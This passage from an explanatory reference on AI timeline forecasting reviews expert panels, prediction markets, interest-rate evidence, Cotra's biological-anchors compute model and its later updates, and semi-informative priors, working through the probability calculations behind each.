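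LEAP's experts are considerably more cautious than the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey, who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. This is odd, because HLMI has to do physical work and be cheaper than human labour, while LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work such as nursing and can cost five times as much as a person. LEAP does set a higher standard of quality, and it requires a product on the market. Those differences could explain some of the fifteen years between 2042 and LEAP's 2057, but probably not all of them.

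In the same wave, panelists answered a question closer to TAI by rating the likely impact of AI by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture and the industrial revolution are at Level 9, and Level 10 includes the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% for AGI by 2039.

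Part of the difference is that 35% is a mean and 20% comes from medians. Some experts may also think that AI can transform the world without matching top professionals in every office job. AI has to exist before it can have an impact on this scale, so a forecaster who accepts the 35% should use at least that for p in 2040, whatever the same panel thinks about AGI.

### What a vote can measure

The institute lets the LEAP panel decide whether AGI has arrived because it needs an outcome to score its forecasters against. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that no outside authority will provide one. But forecasting the panel's vote differs from forecasting AI, and the institute confused the two in its first report on the panel.

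An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. The blogger titotal credits Bouchard in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and explains why the two quantities differ. A predicted share of a vote is not a probability, because a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote is almost certain to win.

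Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute penalised squared errors, so her best answer is the average of these shares weighted by their probabilities, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. If it had penalised absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, which also differs from the 23% she believes.

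The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the answers themselves, because nobody knows how many panelists understood the question, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence and aren't much affected by this error. That is fair to the report as a whole, as titotal accepts. But this question came closest to whether AI would soon transform the world, and readers who wanted a value of p were likely to take the 23%.

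The AGI question of 2026 is better, because it asks for a probability. The event is still a majority vote, however, and the panel might be wrong. If V is a vote that AGI exists:

P(V) = P(V | AGI)·P(AGI) + P(V | no AGI)·(1 − P(AGI))

If a panelist thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising AGI when it exists and a 20% chance of announcing it when it doesn't, then a 23% chance of AGI implies a 36% chance that the panel votes for it. A panelist with the same doubts who gives the vote an 80% chance must give AGI a probability of (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 86%. Doubts about the panel thus make low probabilities of AGI look too high and high ones too low. The definition reduces this distortion by fixing the standard at the performance of professionals in 2025, so the panel can't keep raising it as human workers improve with AI's help.

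Bouchard's remaining complaint was about the choice of scenarios. Even the slowest one included household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher by 2030, so panelists who expected less progress had no option to choose. Those with no firm view may have taken that scenario as a sign of what counts as cautious.

### The tournament of 2022

Before LEAP, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and related events. They worked in teams and could win prizes for written arguments as well as forecasts. For events too distant to check, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say.

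The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–13 survey of AI experts, was to be the judge of AGI. Forecasters gave the probability that he would affirm its existence by three dates. They also estimated when a system would pass a list of tests that the organisers called "advanced AI", including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

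| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Median year for "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these numbers are out of date. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, roughly double the earlier group's figure for 2050, although the two questions define AGI differently and have different judges of whether it has arrived.

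The two groups had months to persuade each other but still disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question by 42%, while the spread among the AI experts roughly tripled. Only five AI experts answered this question, so one of them changing their answer could have caused the increase. Some of the arguments could support either side. For example, teams thought a war might speed up AI through an arms race or slow it down.

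The organisers then sent the forecasters a further survey, without prizes or teamwork, which included two definitions closer to TAI. The superforecasters' median probability was 13% by 2070 for AI that is cheap and can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy to a similar degree. It was 3.8% by 2070 for AI that makes the world economy more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. A forecaster looking for p could therefore take 20.5% for 2050 or 3.8% for 2070 from much the same group.

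The superforecasters' 3.8% by 2070 also conflicts with the 3% they gave for growth of more than 15% in any year up to 2100, in a question that didn't call it transformative AI. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. The experts made the same mistake on a larger scale, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The superforecasters' gap is too small to mean much, but the experts' answers suggest that the words "transformative AI" raised their estimates of the same growth.

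Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved quickly. Hadshar acknowledges little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead. Their forecasts are useful because they come from careful people with good habits, but a record of predicting technology would be a stronger reason to trust them.

### Open questions on Metaculus

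Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a community forecast. Many of the "AGI dates" quoted in public come from two of its questions.

One Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), asks when developers will announce such a system. Its text, which cites older surveys of AI researchers, requires a single unified system that can do several things a typical college-educated person would find easy. One of these is passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the level needed to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

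The other question drops the word "weakly" and includes tasks that only some people can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question's wording, describes a harder, two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text. The criteria also include a robotics threshold, so software alone can't meet them.

On 26 October 2026, the community forecasts on Metaculus were:

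| Question | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

(In June 2026, the medians on Metaculus were June 2028 and February 2033.)

The first date in the table had already passed. Apparently, forecasters either saw a fair chance that an existing system met the "weakly general" criteria and that nobody had yet resolved the question, or hadn't updated their forecasts.

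Combining medians from different questions on this site can produce inconsistent dates. A third question, on the number of months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, has a median of 28.1. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The robotics requirement could explain this, since a superintelligence might not yet meet it. The simpler explanation is that the medians come from different crowds, as about 1,800 people answered the question about weakly general AI and only 357 answered the one about the gap. Even if the same people had answered every question, the medians wouldn't have to add up, just as LEAP's medians don't have to multiply.

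Metaculus gives general AI a 75% chance by October 2036, whereas LEAP's experts give their version of AGI only about 20% by 2039. In the running example, the first forecast gives a P(D) of 40% and the second at most 18%. Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions. A system could pass the long Turing test and handful of other exams that Metaculus requires and still be a poor accountant, whereas LEAP requires it to beat nine out of ten accountants. The forecasters also differ, since people choose which Metaculus questions to answer. Some participants in the 2022 tournament already thought Metaculus was too optimistic about AI.

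Metaculus users don't seem to expect AGI to cause explosive economic growth immediately. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, about half the 15% threshold for transformative AI in the tournament's survey. Only 35 people answered, but the forecast is one more reason to pair the 2030 median for general AI with a lower P(D | AGI).

Hadshar reports that on 21 January 2023 Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave AGI a probability of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters, who had finalised their answers less than three months earlier, gave 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years. Samotsvety required the AGI to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts.

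Both groups were made up of people with proven forecasting ability. Some of the gap for 2030 may be explained by the release of ChatGPT between the two dates, and some by the different criteria, since Samotsvety's system only had to exist while the tournament's had to convince Bostrom. But 1% and 31% are so far apart that people with good records on other questions evidently don't reach the same view of AI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts from five groups of experts, found none of them especially reliable and concluded that they neither establish nor rule out AGI in the near future.

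### What interest rates imply

Investors' beliefs about the future, including about TAI, should affect what they pay for bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected TAI soon.

People who expect to be much richer in thirty years would rather borrow than save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does today. If most people want to borrow, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) applies this reasoning to an economy in which people expect AI to accelerate growth.

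The standard formula is:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, σ = 1 and growth of 1.5%, the rate is 2.5%. If everyone were certain of 8% growth, the rate would be 9%.

People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have little reason to save, since they may not live to spend the money. Interest rates therefore rise whether people expect advanced AI to be good or bad, which is a great advantage of this method. Share prices are much harder to interpret, because AI could enrich some companies and ruin others, and a government might confiscate the profits.

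Chow and his co-authors observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either TAI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly wrong about it.

A rough calculation shows what probability a given rate implies. Let r₀ be the thirty-year real rate that would prevail if nobody expected TAI, and let p be the probability that TAI arrives within thirty years. Take the extreme case in which an extra dollar is worthless after TAI, because people are either fabulously rich or dead. A bond that pays out in thirty years is then valuable only if TAI doesn't arrive, so its price falls by the factor 1 − p:

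e^(−30r) = (1 − p)·e^(−30r₀), which gives p = 1 − e^(−30(r − r₀))

A p of 10% raises the interest rate by 0.35 percentage points, 30% by 1.2 points, 50% by 2.3 points and 90% by 7.7 points. If TAI has a milder effect, the same probability raises the rate by less, so the formula gives the lowest p that could account for a given rise.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used interest rates from 10 May 2023 as evidence against early AGI. The thirty-year real rate was 1.6%. The estimate of p depends heavily on r₀, the rate there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If r₀ was also 1.6%, p is zero. If it was 1%, p is at least 16%, and if it was 0.5%, p is at least 28%. Economists can easily disagree about r₀ by a percentage point, because it also depends on factors such as ageing populations and government borrowing.

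Those low rates were therefore good evidence that investors in 2023 didn't think an imminent explosion of growth was nearly certain. But the rates couldn't be used to tell a p of 5% from one of 20%, a distinction disruption forecasts often need. The same work also cites the one-year rate, then 1.2%, and calls it "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. That goes too far, because in the simple formula a one-year rate depends on growth over the coming year, and someone who expected AGI in 2040 would have had no reason to expect a boom in 2024.

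The market may also be wrong, as Chow and his co-authors acknowledge. An investor who is sure that TAI is coming can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds, but she profits only when other investors come to agree with her. If that takes fifteen years, she may run out of money or clients first. If she expects extinction, she also has no reason to bet on winnings that would arrive only when it happens.

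Other objections concern how people would behave even if they expected TAI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. In the formula, growth means more of what people already buy. If it instead brings treatments or experiences that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar in the future may remain very valuable, and people might save for it. Similarly, a person who fears extinction may keep her pension in case she is wrong, since the decision matters to her only in that case.

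The formula also treats the economy as one person who gets richer. But an office worker who expects AI to take her job expects to be poorer, so she has reason to save more, which pushes rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI redirects income from workers to the people who control it, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Every household therefore has a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand. Interest rates still rise in the model, with one-year rates reaching 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for AI labour.

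If that mechanism is realistic, short-term rates should rise well before TAI arrives, and the 1.2% figure from May 2023 is stronger evidence of what investors expected than the simple formula suggests. But the 10–16% figure depends on Maresca's assumption about who will own the AI, and households that don't share that assumption have no reason to compete.

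## Models based on computing power and on past research effort

Surveys, panels and bond prices show what people believe about AI. Some researchers instead calculate p from things they can measure, such as the price of chips or the number of years people have spent trying to build general AI. These calculations still contain guesses, but a reader can identify each guess and change it.

The best-known example is Bio Anchors, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which treats compute as the main obstacle to TAI. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Cotra forecasts when an AI developer will be able to afford enough compute to train a "transformative model". In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), she describes this as a model that, with many copies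 at work, would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her forecast leaves out the delay before adoption because the definition concerns what the model could do if widely used.

### How much compute TAI would need

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra uses it to estimate how large a transformative model must be. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and if each firing counts as one to ten FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra multiplies this by ten, mainly because engineered designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, and gets 10^16 FLOP per second.

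Training a model takes far more compute than running it for a second. In simplified form, her formula is:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of examples it has to learn from, which rises with the size of the model. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. With round figures of F = 10^16, H = 30 and D = 3 × 10^14, the product is about 10^32 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

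H is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a research programme might get it only after a year, and each example would then take about a million times as much computation as one that lasts 30 seconds. But skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones, which would make the long examples unnecessary. Cotra therefore considers three ranges for H, along with three other ways of guessing the requirement from biology. She calls these six hypotheses anchors and gives each a weight. The typical requirements below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

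| Anchor | Assumption | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain uses from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient design | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and H is several years | 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
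| Medium horizon | H is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | H is between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% | 100% |

To get the evolution figure, Cotra assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that the average one had the brain of a tiny worm and performed 10^4 FLOP per second, and that this continued for about 10^16 seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

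She leaves only a 10% probability for larger requirements because machine learning has already been more efficient than evolution on some tasks. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, less than evolution used in one second. She could accept 25% for this last row, but sees no good argument for 50%.

Each typical requirement in the table is the middle of a wide distribution, and the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra sets the probability of any requirement below 10^23 to zero and reduces it for requirements up to 10^27, because some company would probably have built a transformative model if AlphaStar's compute were enough.

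Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less computation would work, but can see how someone might choose a figure closer to one in three.

### What a developer could afford

The second half of the model projects three trends from 2025 onwards:

- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, starting from about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.
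- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy and can grow only as fast as that economy does.
- Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

By 2050, for example, the price of computation has halved ten times in 25 years, so a dollar buys about 1,000 times as much, or 4 × 10^20 FLOP. One percent of the largest economy is then about $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If better algorithms halve the computation required every three years, each FLOP achieves about 300 times as much as it did at the start, and a developer could afford the equivalent of 6 × 10^34 FLOP with the older algorithms.

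The last step is to find how much of the requirement distribution lies below this number. The number is well above the typical figures for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which have a combined weight of 35%. It is close to the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, so about half of that anchor's 30% weight is added. The total is about 50%. Cotra's full calculation, which uses the whole spread of each anchor and the limits on algorithms, gives about 46%.

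Cotra puts the probability of transformative AI at 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. Most of the growth after 2050 comes from cheaper chips and better algorithms, because spending has reached its ceiling by then. The probability can't exceed 90% this century because Cotra assumes that if transformative AI requires more computing power than any of the anchors, no developer will be able to afford it before 2100.

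### From affordable compute to TAI

These percentages are probabilities that a developer could pay for enough compute. They are not yet probabilities that TAI exists. If C is the event that enough compute is affordable by year t, then:

P(TAI by t) = P(TAI by t | C)·P(C) + P(TAI by t | no C)·(1 − P(C))

The first conditional probability is below 1 because a developer needs more than compute. Karnofsky lists researchers, experiments and, most importantly, a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task it must learn. A company with 10^35 FLOP available can't train a model to run ten-year drug trials if it has no simulation of a drug trial. A government might also forbid the training run, or the company might do it badly the first time.

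P(TAI | no C) is above 0 because someone may find a route that needs less computing power. Cotra mentions that a collection of specialised models could transform the economy before any single model could. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) recounts an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and prominent critic of the report. He thought that if existing methods would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that much of this criticism confuses the report's compute estimates with an overall forecast. Yudkowsky's argument is still a good reason to raise P(TAI | no C) in an overall forecast.

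Suppose a forecaster chooses 0.8 and 0.1 for these two probabilities in 2050. Then p = 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 42%, close to the 46% she started with. The adjustments needn't cancel in other years. For 2030, when a developer would have had little time to use the compute, she might choose 0.5 and 0.02, which would lower the estimate from 8% to about 6%. By 2100, researchers would have had decades to use the compute or find a way to do without it, so she might reasonably choose 0.95 and 0.4, which would raise the estimate from 78% to 83%. These figures are invented to match the report's view that the model is too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out.

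The model reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra adjusted slightly to give an overall median of 2050. She told Filan that she thought the uncertainty outside the model was considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty within it.

### Other people's inputs

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered questions that closely match some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into that model and leaves the requirement distribution unchanged.

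| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |
| Enough compute by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
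| Enough compute by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

(Cotra's spending doubles every two years at first and more slowly later, which is probably why Hadshar gives 2.5.)

In the running example, where P(D) = 0.1 + 0.4p, using 46% directly as p for 2050 gives a P(D) of 28%, while using 20% gives 18%. Spending is the largest cause of the difference. If the cost of the largest run starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $300 million in 2050, compared with $500 billion in Cotra's projection. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but not by enough to offset the lower spending.

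Their own uncertainty was also large. Hadshar repeated the calculation with the optimistic and pessimistic ends of their answers and got 32% and 7% for 2050.

By 2023, Epoch AI already estimated that the most expensive training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, although Cotra's forecast of $1 billion still looked high. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* guesses that both forecasts will turn out wrong, the superforecasters' by much more, and leans towards Cotra on how fast spending will grow. The 20% therefore shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs, but it is a poor estimate of p.

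The superforecasters did not believe the model either. With their inputs, it gives about a 35% chance of enough compute by 2070, but they gave only a 3.8% chance of transformative growth by that year. Perhaps they thought transformative AI would need much more compute than Cotra estimated, or doubted that compute was the main obstacle. Agreement about chip prices and budgets would not have resolved either disagreement.

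### Cotra's revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Epoch AI, in a review of timeline models, puts her revised probabilities at about 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 97% by 2100.

Part of the change concerned hardware. In 2020 she had assumed an older chip, rented at the public price and running at one-third utilisation. The newer chip was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the public price, and utilisation had improved to about half. These corrections raised her figure for FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18.

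A tenfold correction moves the dates by only about two and a half years, because Cotra's three trends combined make effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grow about 2.4 times a year after 2025. Most of the ten-year revision must therefore have come from other changes. She had also come to think that an AI could do less and still be transformative, and had become more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough.

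### The assumptions against five years of data

By 2025 Epoch AI had collected enough data to test these projections. John Crox used the data to update a 2023 successor to Bio Anchors by Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson's model adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives growth rates for most of the factors, and Astral Codex Ten uses these rates to grade both models.

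| Factor | Cotra's assumed growth per year | Growth in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | about 2.2× to 2025, then 1.4× | about 2.5× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35–1.6× |
| Length of training runs | none | some |
| Physical compute | about 2.9× to 2025, then 1.8× | 3.6× or 4–5× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | about 3.7× to 2025, then 2.4× | 10.7× or 12× |

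(The rates for spending before 2025 assume growth from $20 million in 2020. In the last column, where there are two figures, the lower is from Astral Codex Ten and the higher from Crox.)

Cotra's 2020 forecast was close on spending and chip prices. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

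Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early system, by a factor of 44, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because it is easier to optimise for a narrow, well-defined test than for general ability. Her argument was reasonable, but according to Astral Codex Ten, later work found that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover, and that the measured speed can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

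Over five years, growth of 3.7 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 700, while growth of 11 times a year multiplies it by about 160,000. Developers in 2025 therefore had about 230 times as much effective compute as the assumptions imply. Even if growth had then fallen to the 2.4 times a year that Cotra expected, they would have stayed about six years ahead of those assumptions.

Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the year when AI could automate the whole economy. Using Epoch AI's growth rates in the model, Crox gets late 2034. Crox reached 2030 only by also lowering the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to the new growth rates alone.

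That reduction depends on a guess that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the guess determines how much more effective compute is needed to reach 100%. Crox admits that the guess is hard to ground in data. His evidence includes a test in which AI systems matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours, and interviews in which researchers expected early automation to come mostly from software engineering.

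| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation possible |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

After allowing for tighter budgets and other uncertainties, Crox puts the mean at 2030, with an aggressive scenario of 2026 and a conservative one of 2035. These are rough scenarios, not points on a probability distribution, so a forecaster shouldn't treat 2035 as the 90th percentile.

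The same growth can be applied to Cotra's requirement distribution. Crox estimates that the leading systems of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Six years of twelvefold growth would raise this to 3 × 10^33 by the end of 2030. That covers the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and a little more than half of the genome anchor, or about 31% of the distribution, compared with 8% in the original. Developers have already passed the lifetime anchor's typical requirement without producing TAI. Removing that anchor and rescaling the rest gives 0.26/0.95, or about 27%. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the spread of each anchor and differences in how the two models count algorithmic progress, but it shows how much the growth rates alone change the near-term probability.

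Astral Codex Ten also rejects the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can finish, which measures its ability, with Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a model needs in training before anyone can tell whether a change helped. If a model trained mostly to predict the next word can work for hours, that is evidence that short-horizon skills carry over to long tasks, which is a reason to give the anchor more weight. Nobody has yet reached the 10^32 FLOP that the anchor typically requires.

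The model's failure also suggests that its error bars were too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for important quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, and had given a full distribution only for the computing power required. She therefore calculated the 8% probability by 2030 as if the trends were known. If she had allowed for a reasonable chance of much faster algorithmic progress, the same model would have given a higher probability to early dates.

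### How long can the growth last?

The two rates that now matter most are growth in the physical compute used for the largest training runs and growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Crox puts the first at four to five times a year, based on Epoch AI's data, and the second at about three times. The compute rate is better established. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, quotes an older Epoch AI estimate of 4.2 times a year since 2010, so the rate has been fairly steady for over a decade. Efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same score, and the answer depends on the score they choose.

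An error in the efficiency figure would have a fairly small effect on the forecast. At twelvefold annual growth, it takes about five years to get from 10^27 to Crox's requirement of 2 × 10^32. If algorithms improve only 1.7 times a year, the rate for the image classifiers, it takes about six. Faster growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to the requirement. Raising the requirement tenfold adds about 11 months if growth is 12 times a year, but more than two and a half years at Cotra's 2.4.

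These delays are short only if growth continues, and physical compute grows mainly because companies spend more on it. Crox calculates that companies can keep up the pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next models, and about as much again to serve customers. He therefore assumes slower growth in compute from 2025 onwards, and reduces growth in algorithms by half as much.

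If he is right, the hazard rate is unusually high until about 2030 and then falls, because later years add much less compute. Neither of the hypothetical forecasters at the start of this reference had an arrival distribution shaped like this. Extending the current pace to 2040 would overestimate p for that year, and averaging over the whole period would underestimate p for 2030.

Cotra's model assumes that the price of compute falls steadily, which may soon prove wrong. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) observes that the compute of leading AI companies triples each year while Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold, and argues that compute prices have been rising as part of the market's adjustment to this gap. Chips can keep improving while their price rises, if enough companies compete for a limited supply. A large price rise would reduce how much compute a given budget can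 buy, but the revenue growth behind it would also allow bigger budgets than Cotra expected.

### Estimating the requirement from text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, replaces the biological anchors with measurements of language models. These models learn by predicting the next word, and their errors shrink in a regular way as compute increases. Some error will always remain because human writing is partly unpredictable, but any error above that minimum measures how far the model's writing differs from a person's. Halving this excess error roughly doubles the amount of text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the two apart. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers that pass for a scientist's, and so can presumably do the intellectual work that goes into one.

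Suppose each hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess error. A model that can pass for a person over 1,000 words then needs three more halvings, or a million times as much compute, to pass over 8,000. The forecaster chooses the length that would make AI transformative, calculates the compute needed, and applies the same kinds of trend as in Bio Anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound, since an AI can do useful work without imitating people perfectly. This holds only if the regular improvement continues far beyond the models tested so far, and if there is enough text to train on. The choice of length is also a judgement, and plays much the same role as Cotra's horizon.

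### A probability from failed attempts

People have tried to build general AI since the 1950s and have not succeeded. Someone who distrusts all these projections can take a simpler approach and estimate the chance of success in the next few decades from that record alone.

Davidson takes this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an earlier work than his model of AI-assisted research. He treats the history of AI as a series of trials, all of them failures so far. Let f be the probability, before anyone began, that the first trial would succeed. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is:

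1 / (n + 1/f)

If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the probability of an event when nothing is known beyond its past record. In 1956, when the field began, the rule would have implied a 50% chance of general AI within a year. Davidson considers this far too high and uses a much smaller f.

The probability of at least one success in the next m trials follows by multiplying the chances of failure, most of which cancel:

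m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

If each calendar year since 1956 is one trial, n = 64 at the end of 2020. With f = 1/300, the forecast probability for the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or 4.2%.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort because far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s. A trial can instead be defined as a year of one researcher's work, or as a certain amount of compute. If the average year from 2021 to 2036 contains as much effort as two average years before 2021, the 16 years count as 32 trials and the probability becomes 8.1%. If it contains as much effort as five, the probability is 18%.

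The choice of unit can also produce absurd results. If each FLOP is a trial and total compute quadruples every year, the next year will contain three times as many trials as all of history so far. Unless f is tiny, the formula gives about a 75% chance of success within that year, and it would have given the same chance in every earlier year. Counting each 1% increase in total compute as a trial makes more sense, because going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP then counts the same as going from 10^25 to 10^26.

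Davidson combines the results from several kinds of trial. Epoch AI gives his overall probabilities as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. In the running example, 11% gives a P(D) of 14% for 2050, half the 28% from Cotra's model.

The obvious objection is that f is arbitrary, since nobody in 1956 could have measured the chance of building general AI within a year. The consequences are easy to calculate for yearly trials:

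| f | Chance of 64 failures in a row | Chance of success by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1.5% |

Davidson has two replies. One is to weight different values of f by how well they fit the record. Someone who starts with equal confidence in 1/2, 1/100 and 1/1,000 should, after 64 failures, give them weights of about 1%, 39% and 60%. This nearly rules out Laplace's value of 1/2, and the combined forecast is 4.6%. But the record barely helps to decide between 1/100 and 1/1,000, because a long run of failures was likely under either value, and their forecasts differ by a factor of six.

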